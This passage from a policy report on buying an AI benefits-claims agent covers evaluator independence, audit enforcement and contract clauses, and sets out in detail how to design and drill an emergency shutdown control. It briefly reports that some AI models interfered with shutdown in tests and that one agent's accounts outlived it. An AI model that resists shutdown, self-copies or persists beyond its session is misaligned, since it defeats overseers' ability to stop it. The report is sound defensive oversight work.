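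Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before either of the new dates. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could change those dates, but the dates in the statutes would still apply. Oregon's proposal on third-party review is due more than four months before California's criteria, so Oregon can plan to accept California's designations but cannot yet check what they will require.

### Proposals to license and assign evaluators

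A state report published in November 2026 proposes considerable changes to this voluntary system. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The Government Operations Agency wrote the report in consultation with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

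The report recommends that the state license independent verification organizations and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or lack expertise, according to CalMatters. It also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, instead of letting AI companies hire the evaluator. UA.News reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* that evaluators would get sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

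Of these proposals, assignment comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. But the report only recommends that the state consider it, so a law that followed the report could require every large developer to have an independent evaluation and still let the developer pick the evaluator. The threat of losing a licence might restrain the worst evaluators, but it would do little about one that meets every formal standard and interprets doubtful results in the developer's favour.

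N-9-26 had also asked whether large developers should have designated evaluators working in their laboratories. These evaluators could see problems that a visitor would miss, but they would also spend every day with the people whose work they judge, so rotating them between laboratories would be sensible.

None of this is law. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. Legislators do not return until 7 December. Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but the statement CalMatters quoted did not mention evaluators.

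The November report also covers only catastrophic risk. A licensed evaluator might be excellent at testing whether a model can help build a weapon but know nothing about benefit claims. The report argues that a system of credentialed evaluators would make it easier to test for other harms later, which is plausible but doesn't help an agency that is buying now.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar federal arrangement, in which a clearinghouse funded by voluntary company fees would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. It argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside evaluators the companies select. That is somewhat overstated, since CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it fairly describes most evaluations of closed models. The voluntary fee is the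 weak point, because the developers with the most to hide could decline to join. A state that bought only from participating developers would give them a reason to join, although such a condition would need a clear link to the product being bought.

### How New York City's audit rule went largely unmet

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the previous year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

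Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or has decided it isn't covered.

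*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 people with experience of the system and found that auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and from the companies that sold the tools. The law also left the companies involved to decide much of what "independent auditor" meant.

The city did little to find violations. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the Comptroller's auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached that department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

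A purchasing agency is in a better position because it knows which product it is buying and can state in the solicitation that the condition applies. It doesn't need a job applicant to complain, and it can withhold approval until the report arrives. But someone still has to read the report, and a benefits agency that files it without reading it repeats the city's mistake at greater expense. The solicitation should name the official who will decide whether the report meets the condition, and that official needs enough technical help to recognize a weak report.

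### What cloud security programs can teach

U.S. federal agencies already share outside assessments of cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011. A cloud provider normally hires an accredited assessor, which checks the service against a published set of security controls, such as rules on passwords, encryption and backups. Agencies can then read and reuse the detailed results. Under a 2022 law, they must generally presume that an existing assessment is adequate, although each agency still decides whether to use the service.

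GovRAMP, a nonprofit called StateRAMP until 2025, does much the same for state and local governments. It uses the same kind of accredited assessors and lets participating governments see a provider's security documents. Both programs require providers to keep reporting on their security after the first assessment.

Sharing assessments matters because they are expensive. In 2024, the US Government Accountability Office collected cost estimates that ran into the millions of dollars for some services. No city would pay that for one contract, but a provider may accept the cost if the result gives it access to a large market.

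In both programs, the company being assessed normally chooses and pays the assessor, as in Gujarat's old system. Several safeguards limit the harm. An outside body accredits the assessors, the controls are the same for everyone, and government reviewers can read the full results and ask questions. Assessors are also restricted from assessing security work on which they advised the provider. These safeguards are worth copying, although nobody appears to have tested them in an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

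The process is harder to copy for AI behaviour. An assessor can be fairly certain whether a service encrypts its data, and experts largely agree that it should. But an evaluator can only sample an agent's behaviour, so no comparable list of controls would show that the agent will stay within its authorized scope.

A cloud service is also much the same for every customer, but a seller configures an agent for each agency. Most agencies could therefore reuse only the report on the base model. Changes to an agent are also harder to track, because a provider's monthly security scan can find an unpatched server but won't show that a new model version has started to ignore instructions.

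A FedRAMP or GovRAMP authorization is useful evidence about the servers and the protection of claimants' data, and it can save the evaluator from checking them again. It does not show that the seller's agent behaves safely.

### Finding an evaluator before the lists exist

Qualified evaluators are scarce. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), an opinion article, argued that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The 70% figure overstates the loss to independent testing, because the private sector includes companies that test other companies' models. But the shortage is real, and every conflict-of-interest rule reduces the number of eligible evaluators.

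Licensing could make the shortage worse if small organizations can't afford to apply. It could also attract new evaluators by making the qualifications clear. California's November report recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, which would raise the price of evaluations. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service. If evaluators could use CalCompute, they would depend less on free credits from developers.

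An agency can partly avoid the shortage of evaluators by dividing the work. Only a few organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and the agency can often rely on their existing reports. Testing the benefits agent for accuracy and bias requires people who understand benefit claims and statistics. A university, a software testing company or the state's own auditor might do that well. A security company can handle the hijacking tests.

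The agency can also run a small version of the Gujarat system without waiting for the state. It could publish the qualifications it requires, invite evaluators to apply and approve all who meet them, which avoids the legal problem of naming a single supplier. It would then draw one at random for each purchase. The seller would pay a fixed fee into an account controlled by the agency, which would release the money when the evaluator delivers a complete report, whatever the result. Even if only two evaluators qualify, the draw is better than letting the seller choose.

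Applicants should provide examples of their earlier evaluations and the names and experience of the people who will do the work. They should also state what share of their income comes from the seller or the developer, counting free computing as income. There is no obvious point at which that share becomes too large, but an evaluator can probably afford to lose 5% of its income and cannot afford to lose half.

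An agency in any state can copy much of the wording for the evaluator's contract from California's statutes, including the ban on result-based payment, the rule against auditing one's own work, the 12-month rule on former employees and the duty to report gaps in access. The agency should also require the evaluator to send the full report to the agency and the seller on the same day, so that the seller cannot negotiate changes first. The seller can still attach a written reply to the report to correct factual mistakes.

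An agency that signs a multi-year contract before the California designations begin should also plan for them, for example by requiring a state-designated evaluator to do later retests once at least three are available for that kind of system. If the requirement took effect earlier, there might be only one such evaluator. It could set its own price and waiting time, and a seller with an urgent update would have no alternative.

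## Specifying and testing the emergency shutdown control

The benefits agent could pass every test in its evaluation and still fail in use, because tests can miss rare errors and can't cover every trick an attacker might try. The agency therefore also needs a way to stop the agent quickly.

A solicitation that asks only for "a kill switch" is as vague as one that asks for "a safety evaluation". California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the bill summary in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. A court might eventually decide what "promptly" means, but an official doing acceptance testing needs a specific time limit. A usable requirement states which actions must stop, how soon, who can stop them, and what condition the claims must be in afterwards.

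### The layers of an agency-side stop

Staff can interrupt an agent at several points, and most of these interruptions leave something else running:

| Step | What staff do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause new work | Stop sending claims to the agent | The agent carries on with claims it has already opened |
| Cut tool permissions | Switch off the tools that change records, send letters or approve payments | The agent can still read claimants' data |
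| Revoke credentials | Cancel the agent's logins to the case system and all other systems | A session that is already open may last until it expires |
| Block network access | Close the connection between the agent and the agency's systems | An agent on the seller's servers can still send out data it has copied |
| End running processes | Shut down the programs that run the agent | Server software may restart them automatically |
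| Preserve logs | Lock the records of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions | Staff cannot recover anything the system never logged |
| Start the fallback process | Send waiting claims to staff | Too few staff may be available |

The agency should rely most on revoking credentials, because this happens in its own case system and doesn't depend on the seller's software. But the agent needs its own login, because if it shares an account with the program that prints payment letters, revoking that account stops the letters too. The solicitation should require a separate credential for each system the agent uses, and a complete list of these credentials. If the agent can start other agents, the list must include their credentials.

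Ending a program erases whatever it held in memory, so the system should continuously copy the agent's logs to storage that the agent cannot alter. Staff can then stop the agent immediately if it is causing harm, without delaying to save evidence.

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so none of the shutdown steps should depend on the model's cooperation. A button that only sends the agent a message to stop is therefore not an emergency shutdown control.

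In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large organizations run so many connected models, agents and outside services, numbering in the thousands, that shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent itself. The executive says organizations should instead know which credentials and network paths each agent can use, and be able to revoke its access to one system without affecting anything else. The article adds that no shutdown power would have prevented Anthropic's testing incidents, in which a misconfiguration connected supposedly isolated environments to the internet.

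The advice is sound, but it describes an agency-side stop, not an alternative to one. An agency that can cut off one AI agent from one system within a minute has the control it needs. The point about prevention is true but a weak objection, because a shutdown control is meant to limit the damage after a failure.

### Immediate and controlled stops

Factories have a similar problem with machines. A moving machine can injure someone, but cutting its power at the wrong moment can make it drop whatever it is holding. Machine-safety standards therefore define three ways of stopping:

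- **Category 0** cuts power to the moving parts immediately. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes this as an uncontrolled stop.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- **Category 2** is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on, according to Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives.

Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that an emergency stop is a safety function that a single human action must start. According to *Stop Categories*, the main international and US standards allow only stop Categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, but a Canadian standard also permits Category 2.

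For the benefits agent, a Category 0 stop would immediately revoke its credentials and block its connection, even if it was in the middle of a claim. In a Category 1 stop, the agent would receive no new claims, software would complete or reverse the open ones, and the agent would then lose its access. A Category 2 stop would pause the agent but leave its logins working, which is useful while staff look into something odd. The agency should not accept a Category 2 stop as the emergency shutdown control, because a hijacked agent that resumed work would still have all its access.

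*Stop Categories* notes that a Category 2 stop is likely the best choice for machines that need power to stay in a safe state. An agency's equivalent is a system that protects people while it runs, such as one that screens calls for emergencies. Shutting it off without a replacement could be more dangerous than leaving it on with reduced functions.

A machine's brakes can work properly when another part has failed, but in the benefits agent the failed part may be the model itself. A controlled stop that lets the model finish its open claims would then rely on the part that has failed. Ordinary software outside the model should complete or reverse those claims instead.

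The agent handles five claims a minute, so if each takes four minutes, about 20 will usually be open when it is shut down. An immediate stop could leave one claimant with an approved payment but an address that hasn't been updated, and another with a rejection letter but no rejection on file.

Good design can prevent most of this. The case system can hold all the changes for a claim and save them together at the end, so an interruption leaves the record unchanged. Irreversible steps, such as mailing a letter or releasing a payment, should come last. Each payment also needs a unique number, so the case system rejects a duplicate if someone processes the same claim again.

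### Who may stop the agent, and who may restart it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that publishes technical standards, covers deactivation in Manage 2.4, a provision of its AI Risk Management Framework. According to the copy in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, organizations should have mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. For the benefits agency, superseding could mean that staff decide claims themselves and treat the agent's output as a suggestion. Disengaging could mean cutting the agent off from the case system, and deactivating could mean shutting it down.

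A shutdown can also cover only part of a system. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, the privacy group EPIC's summary of NIST's practical advice, includes decisions to bypass or deactivate single components. For instance, the benefits agency could switch off the payment tool and leave the document reader running.

A solicitation that requires only "compliance with the NIST framework" would give officials little to test. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for documented roles, systems that can fail safely, safety metrics that reflect response times, and contingency processes for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers. But the framework specifies no signals or response times. It also states that its actions are not a checklist, and NIST is revising it.

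The Secure Controls Framework's *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies* (2026) turns Manage 2.4 into ready-made wording that requires an organization to define the criteria for deactivation and the people responsible, but the agency still has to fill in both. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises the same problem with the emergency shutdown laws under discussion in California and Congress. It argues that a law can easily create the power to shut down AI, but somebody must know what evidence justifies using it, who may act, and whether the procedure works.

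Any trained claims supervisor on duty should be able to stop the agent with one action and without asking permission. A supervisor who expects blame for delaying payments will hesitate, so the agency should state in writing that it will not discipline anyone for a mistaken stop made in good faith. The agent should run only when someone with this authority is on duty.

The control also needs protection against accidental activation and deliberate misuse. Machine standards require designers to prevent accidental activation, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which describes an older edition of the international standard on emergency stops. With an AI agent, anyone who took over the control could halt benefit payments, so it should require a login and record who used it. The login should only let the user stop the agent, so that someone who stole it could not change the agent's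 permissions.

Restarting the agent should be harder than shutting it down. The agency could require approval from two people, such as the manager of the benefits service and the head of security, after they have found the cause. If the repair involved a new model or wider permissions, the evaluator may need to retest the agent first. The agency could then begin with a tenth of the normal load, 240 claims a day, with staff checking every result before it takes effect.

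For shutdowns that the state orders, California's November report proposes using the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lifting the order once the imminent danger has passed, and investigating afterwards, UA.News reported. An agency could adopt the last two rules unchanged, but the first is harder to follow in an emergency. A supervisor who sees the agent changing the wrong records may not know whether the cause is a software fault or an attack, so they should use the full stop first and restore functions later.

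### Signals that should trigger a stop

Supervisors also need to know what to look for. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague, and so is behaviour inconsistent with the agent's intended use. NIST's own explanation of Manage 2.4 acknowledges that such behaviour does not always increase risk. An agent that starts writing longer letters than intended is hardly an emergency. The agency should choose events that its own systems can observe, and decide on the response in advance:

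| Signal | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to open a record outside the day's queue | Hijacking, or a search for a shortcut | Automatic loss of write access |
| The agent tries to contact an unlisted outside address | Hijacking or a data leak | Automatic network block |
| The agent takes more than 60 actions on a claim instead of the usual 20 | A loop | Automatic pause of that claim |
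| The agent rejects more than 80 claims in an hour instead of the usual 60 | Falling accuracy, or an unusual batch of claims | Staff approve every rejection |
| The agent's logs stop arriving | A monitoring failure or tampering | Automatic pause |

The agent handles 300 claims an hour, and in the earlier example it rejected one in five, or about 60. The number would exceed 80 by chance in about one hour out of 500, or once every three months of operation. If a fault raised the rejection rate from 20% to 30%, the signal would catch it in the first full hour about 88% of the time. By then, the agent would have wrongly rejected about 30 people's claims.

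Checking more often doesn't help much. In six minutes, a faulty agent would reject about nine claims instead of the usual six, but a healthy agent also rejects nine or more in about one six-minute period out of eight. A single attempt at a forbidden action is enough to raise the alarm, so the agency can expect fast detection only for failures that involve forbidden actions. To limit the harm from gradual mistakes, it needs human review of rejections and regular checks of finished claims.

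### How much happens before the agent stops

Suppose the benefits agent starts changing records outside its queue, and the agency has an alarm for this but no automatic response. Staff notice the alarm six minutes after the first bad action. They spend ten minutes finding a manager and agreeing to stop the agent, and the stop takes another four minutes to reach every system. At 100 actions a minute and 20 actions per claim, the delays add up as follows:

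| Stage | Minutes | Actions | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 | 600 | 30 |
| Decision | 10 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Propagation | 4 | 400 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Credential that stays valid | up to 60 | up to 6,000 | up to 300 |
| Worst case | 80 | 8,000 | 400 |

The credential can cause the longest delay. In many systems, an agent that logs in receives a temporary digital pass, called an access token, which it presents with each action. The case system may check only that the token is genuine and has not expired. Revoking the login stops the agent from getting a new token, but the old one still works. If tokens last 60 minutes and staff only revoke the login, the agent might continue for up to an hour. The average would be about half an hour, because some of the 60 minutes will usually have passed already.

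Making tokens expire sooner is an easy fix. If they expired after five minutes, the agent could take at most 500 further actions. The case system could also check every action against a list of revoked tokens, or staff could block the agent's network connection when they revoke its token. Either measure would remove most of the delay.

The decision stage is the next one to shorten. If the supervisor on duty can stop the agent without anyone else's approval, the decision might take two minutes instead of ten. Together with five-minute tokens, this would reduce the worst case from 80 minutes and 400 affected claims to 17 minutes and 85 claims. Automatic loss of write access would reduce it much further because it requires no decision.

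The agency could also delay the agent's changes before they take effect. If the case system held each change for 30 minutes, staff who stopped the agent 20 minutes after a fault began could discard every change it had made since then. The hold would also catch changes made with a leftover token, if the stop froze the queue of waiting changes. Few claimants would mind waiting another half hour. Holding changes would not work for a system that dispatches ambulances, and it cannot recover data the agent has already sent out.

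The agency can get some idea of what it should be willing to pay for a faster stop from the staff time needed to repair affected claims. If each claim takes one person 20 minutes to check and correct, 100 claims take about 33 hours and 400 take about 133.

### What a developer can and cannot switch off

In a vendor-side stop, the developer can disable the account through which the agent uses the model, withdraw one version of the model, or stop serving the model entirely. It can also end running sessions, as happened to Fable 5 users in June. If the seller runs the rest of the agent on its own servers, the seller can shut that down too.

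Stopping the model does not necessarily stop the agent. The seller's software may already have queued actions, which it may complete without calling the model again. It may also switch automatically to a substitute model, which would restart the agent moments after an emergency stop. The control must therefore block this switch and clear the queued actions.

If a reseller serves all its customers through one account with the developer, the developer can't cut off the benefits agency without cutting off the others, so it may hesitate. A separate account for each agency avoids this problem.

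A developer has no control over copies of its model that other people hold. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with enough computing power can then run it. A stop routine built into the published software would do little good, because whoever runs the copy can remove it. California's SB 1047 did not cover such copies, and a California Assembly analysis of the bill said that the models open-source developers downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

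If the benefits agency runs such a model on its own computers, the agency controls every way to shut it down, including the power switch. No outside company can withdraw the model, which is an advantage for a public service. But agency staff must be able to find and stop every copy, including those on test servers, and turn off any software that restarts them. The solicitation should require the seller to list where it has installed copies and show staff how to stop them.

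Neither kind of stop can undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. It may have created accounts, scheduled other programs to run or sent files to outside servers, and these can outlast it, as an agent's accounts did in AISI's July incident. After a stop, staff should use the logs to find and remove anything the agent created.

California's November report recommends that developers work with cloud providers to prepare shutdown procedures for suspending training, disabling agents and limiting access, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent bodies would regularly test whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report also acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable.

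These tests would be valuable to a purchasing agency, which could not run them itself. Jason Goldman, one of the experts who advised on the report, listed whether a model can be "reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Until such tests exist, an agency can ask a developer for the results of the developer's own shutdown drills, but should treat them as self-reported evidence.

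### Why the agency needs its own stop

A seller might offer to handle emergencies itself, with a telephone line that staff can call at any time. This would save the agency some work but leave a public service dependent on the seller.

The seller might stop the agent too slowly. It cannot tell from its own servers that a claimant's record is wrong, so it has to rely on the caller's report. It may want its own engineers to confirm the fault before it cuts off a paying customer, and it may then have to contact the developer. If this takes 30 minutes longer than a stop by the agency itself, the agent will take another 3,000 actions and affect another 150 claims. The seller may also be dealing with the same fault at 50 other customers.

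The opposite danger is that the vendor or developer stops the agent when the agency wants it to continue. The suspension of Fable 5, for instance, was unrelated to how any customer used the model. A vendor might also withdraw a model over a billing dispute or to replace old versions, and an attacker who broke into the vendor's systems could stop the service for every agency at once.

An agency-side stop solves only the first problem. To handle the second, in which the vendor stops the service, the agency needs advance notice of planned withdrawals, an automatic alert when the vendor stops the service without notice, and a fallback process that doesn't depend on the vendor. The contract's remedies determine what the vendor owes the agency if it breaks a promise about these protections.

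The agency should still ask for a vendor-side stop as a backup. If each stop failed 14% of the time and the failures were unrelated, both would fail together about 2% of the time. The failures would not be unrelated if both stops depended on the vendor's control panel, because one fault in the panel would disable them both.

### Running a drill

Acceptance testing can show that each part of the control works. A drill tests whether staff can use the parts together during an ordinary working day. NIST's framework asks organizations to demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to those of its real use. The agency can come close by running the drill on a copy of the case system that receives a normal load of claims:

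1. The agency's internal auditor chooses a time without telling the supervisors on duty, and has a copy of the agent change a decoy record outside its queue. The clock starts with that change.
2. The auditor records when the alarm appears, when a supervisor presses stop, and when the case system accepts the agent's last action. The last time must come from the case system's log, because a control panel may show "stopped" too early.
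3. The auditor tries to use the agent's old logins and access tokens, and watches for an hour to see whether any part of the agent restarts.
4. Staff sort the claims that were open at the stop into completed, reversed and needing repair. The three numbers must add up to the number of open claims.
5. The auditor compares the agent's logs with the case system's log and looks for missing actions.
6. Staff process the first urgent claims by hand, and the two authorized people approve the restart.

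The agency could require that no action is accepted and no token works more than one minute after the supervisor presses stop, and that every claim is accounted for. An agency with the four-minute propagation time in the example would fail. The log would show which system was slow, because it records where the agent's last actions went.

The auditor should hold some drills under difficult conditions, for example when the usual supervisor is on leave, when the seller's control panel is out of service, or during the last hour before a holiday. The agency should also stop the real agent at least once a year, since the copy may have different logins or network settings. A 30-minute stop would delay about 150 claims. To test the vendor-side stop, the agency can ask the seller to cut off a test account and measure how long that takes.

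Even a long record of successful drills is fairly weak evidence. With the formula used earlier for test claims, 20 drills without a failure give a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

so the control could still fail about 14% of the time. At four drills a year, the agency would need five years to get even this far. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 successful drills. The times are uncertain as well. If conditions stay the same, there is a one in 21 chance that the next stop will take longer than the slowest of the 20 drills.

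Automated tests can provide much more evidence about the technical part. A program could stop a copy of the agent every night and check that its credentials no longer work, and 300 successful nights would lower the upper bound on that part's failure rate to about 1%. The agency still needs drills with people, because these tests don't measure whether a supervisor will notice an alarm or hesitate to act. It should also restart the count after a major change to the agent, because old successes are poor evidence about a new system.

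### False alarms and the cost of stopping

An overly sensitive alarm can disrupt the service. If a monitor checks the agent every minute, or 9,600 times a month, and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks, it will produce about ten false alarms a month. If each one stopped the agent for two hours, the agency would delay about 5,760 claims, or 12% of its monthly total. A long enough delay may cause people who depend on benefits to miss a rent payment.

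Staff would also stop taking the alarm seriously. The monitor would give about 115 false alarms a year, so if real faults occur twice a year, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. A supervisor who has checked 60 alarms and found nothing will probably be slow to react to the next one.

The agency can work out how much evidence it needs to justify a full stop. A two-hour stop delays 600 claims. Letting a faulty agent run for those two hours damages up to 600 claims. If the agency considers a damaged claim 20 times as bad as a delayed one, it should stop the agent whenever the chance of a real fault is above one in 20. An alarm alone doesn't raise the chance that high, but an alarm together with one wrongly changed record easily does.

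This is a good reason to combine automatic and human decisions. The monitor can pause the agent automatically for 15 minutes while a supervisor looks at the record that caused the alarm. Ten pauses a month would delay about 750 claims by a few minutes each, which few claimants would notice. The supervisor then lets the agent continue or orders a full stop. The most serious signals, such as an attempt to contact an unlisted address, should still block the connection until somebody has investigated.

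The harm from a full stop depends mostly on the fallback process. NIST's framework, as quoted in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, calls for organizations to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" when they manage AI risks. In practice, a fallback needs people, and an agency that bought the agent to save labor will not have enough of them. If an employee takes 15 minutes per claim and works eight hours a day, the agency would need 75 employees to replace the agent completely.

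It could plan to handle only the urgent claims by hand. If one claim in ten is urgent, eight employees would be needed to handle 240 a day. The other 2,160 would wait, creating a backlog of 6,480 claims after three days. The agent could clear the backlog in under two nights of extra work, but it would be running at full speed with few staff present, just after a failure. Clearing it gradually during office hours would be safer.

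A longer stop needs a different plan. If the agent had depended on Fable 5 in June, almost 26,000 claims would have been waiting after twelve working days, even with eight people handling the urgent ones. The agency would need its tested substitute model or an arrangement to borrow staff from other offices. If the law allows, it could also pay claimants a provisional amount and correct it later.

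Employees also lose skills they don't use, and a manual process that nobody has followed for two years may no longer work. The agency could have staff process 1% of claims by hand year-round. At 15 minutes each, those 480 claims a month would take 120 hours, or about three-quarters of one employee's time. If staff chose the claims at random, the agency could also use the results to check the agent's accuracy regularly.

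## Writing the clauses and enforcing them

A seller owes the agency only the tests, drills and warnings that the contract requires. Each duty therefore needs a deadline, a way to check it and a consequence if the seller fails to meet it. Suppose the $1 million contract in the benefits example runs for two years, so the agency pays about $41,700 a month.

### From definitions to acceptance

The contract should define the system as everything the seller delivers: the model, instructions, tools, permissions, data connections and safeguards. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) add "any new versions thereof" to their definition, so the seller's duties continue after an update. But if the contract asks for "an evaluation of the system", the seller can argue that the original report covers every later version. To avoid this, the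 contract can use a separate term, such as "Tested Version", for the exact combination the evaluator examined, and allow only that combination to write to the case system.

Many developers serve a model under a general name that always points to the latest release and under a dated name that stays fixed. The contract should require the dated name. If the logs record that name for every claim, the agency can spot an unannounced switch.

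A bidder can submit the report on the base model with its bid if that report already exists. The report on the finished agent usually has to wait until after the award, when the agency has turned the other bidders away and lost much of its bargaining power. The agency can keep some of that power by asking the second-ranked bidder to hold its offer open for 120 days. If the agent hasn't passed by then, the agency ends the contract without payment and turns to the second-ranked bidder.

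Sellers may resist handing over the full report. Johnson and colleagues found that AI companies often cited intellectual property when cities asked for basic information. The contract can let the seller mark trade secrets, which the agency then protects from public release as far as the law allows. But the seller should not be able to remove that material from the agency's copy.

The agency should declare acceptance, and only after the system passes an evaluation and a shutdown drill. Under the Commission's clauses, "Delivery" happens when the supplier informs the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions. A benefits agency that tied its first payment to Delivery would be paying based only on the supplier's statement.

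The duty to report incidents needs a short deadline. The agent can process 7,200 claims in 72 hours, a common limit for reporting security incidents. A telephone call within four hours would cut that to 1,200, and the written report can follow. Australia's model AI clauses require notice if people or property are harmed or critical infrastructure is disrupted, according to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025). The benefits agency would also want the definition of an incident to include a blocked attempt to open a forbidden record, and a fault that the seller has found in the same version at another customer.

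### When a change needs new tests

Suppose the developer announces, nine months into the contract, that it will retire the agent's model in 60 days and offers a newer one. The seller may regard this as a free upgrade, but the evaluator has not tested the agent with the newer model.

The contract should list the changes that matter, because "material change" invites an argument each time:

| Change | Notice | What the evaluator repeats |
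|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | 60 days | All tests of the agent and a shutdown drill, with a new report on the base model |
| The seller adds a tool or widens permissions | 30 days | Scope and hijacking tests, and a drill |
| The seller or developer changes a safeguard | 14 days | Misuse and hijacking tests |
| The seller rewrites the agent's instructions | 14 days | Scope tests and 300 test claims |
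| The seller installs an urgent security fix | Within 24 hours afterwards | The tests that match the fix, within 30 days |
| The agency changes its benefit rules or connects new data | The agency tells the seller | Accuracy and bias tests |
| The seller corrects a help screen | Monthly list | Nothing |

The following wording covers the duty to announce changes:

> *Change.* The Seller shall run the System only on the Tested Version. The Seller shall give the notice in Schedule 2 before any Listed Change, and shall pass on the Developer's notice of a change within two working days of receiving it. The Seller shall not apply a Listed Change to the Agency's service without the Agency's written consent, except for an urgent security fix, which the Seller shall report within 24 hours.

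The agency's right to consent does not stop the developer from withdrawing the old model, so the length of notice is important. Checking 3,000 test claims takes 250 hours, or about 11 working days for three experts. With the other tests and the report, one round could easily take 30 days. A 60-day notice gives the seller time to correct a failure and try again. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), a draft federal clause asks for only 30 days. That would leave no time for a second round. If the new combination still fails, the agency has to use the tested substitute model or its fallback process.

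The clause on re-testing then determines what the agent may do in the meantime:

> *Re-testing.* After a Listed Change, the System shall not write to the Agency's records until the Evaluator has repeated the Schedule 2 tests on claims the Seller has not seen, and the System has met the original pass marks. A version that passes becomes the Tested Version. After an urgent security fix, the System may continue for up to 30 days while the Evaluator completes the tests. The Seller pays for tests after its own or the Developer's changes, and the Agency pays for tests after the Agency's changes.

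The words "original pass marks" stop the seller from negotiating a lower standard once the agency depends on the agent. The agency pays for some tests because it causes some of the failures. Johnson Winter Slattery criticised the Australian clauses for overlooking the buyer's part in failures, since the buyer often controls the data that goes into the system.

Re-testing can become expensive. If a full repeat costs $60,000 and the developer replaces the model every six months, the three repeats in a two-year contract would cost $180,000, nearly as much as the $200,000 assumed for the original evaluation. Bidders will add this to their prices. The agency can reduce the cost by allowing only one planned replacement a year, unless the developer withdraws the model sooner, but it will sometimes have to wait for a better model.

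Small changes can also add up. A seller might edit the instructions ten times without any single edit seeming important, and staff may stop reporting them. Testing 300 claims every quarter, whether or not anyone has reported a change, would catch a large drop in accuracy and takes about 25 hours of expert time.

### Promises that only the developer can keep

The seller can promise a vendor-side stop within 15 minutes even though the developer's standard terms include no such promise. If the stop fails, the agency can claim damages from the seller, but the agent will have kept running. The agency usually can't enforce the promise against the developer because the two have no contract.

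The problem is worse if a reseller holds the contract, because the reseller may have written none of the software and may employ nobody who could test or stop it. It also has little bargaining power with the developer. If a tenth of the contract price goes to the developer for use of the model, the developer earns $50,000 a year from this agency and is unlikely to rewrite its standard terms for that amount.

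A drafter should first identify the duties that the seller can perform alone. The seller can fix the model version, keep logs, and route all the agent's requests to the model through a program the seller controls. Cutting the connection at that program stops the agency's service without the developer's help. The developer is needed for only a few duties, mainly early notice of a model's retirement, deeper access for the evaluator, and reports of faults that only the developer can see.

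For these, the agency can ask for the developer's signature:

> *Flow-down.* Before the System enters use, the Seller shall give the Agency the Developer's signed agreement to the duties in Schedule 3, which the Agency may enforce directly against the Developer. If the Developer refuses a duty, the Seller shall say so in its bid and describe how it will protect the Agency instead. The Developer's refusal does not excuse the Seller from any duty the Seller has accepted.

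The second sentence lets the agency see the problem while it can still choose. If only one bidder reports a refusal, the agency can prefer another. If all of them report the same refusal, the agency must protect itself in some other way or buy a different kind of product.

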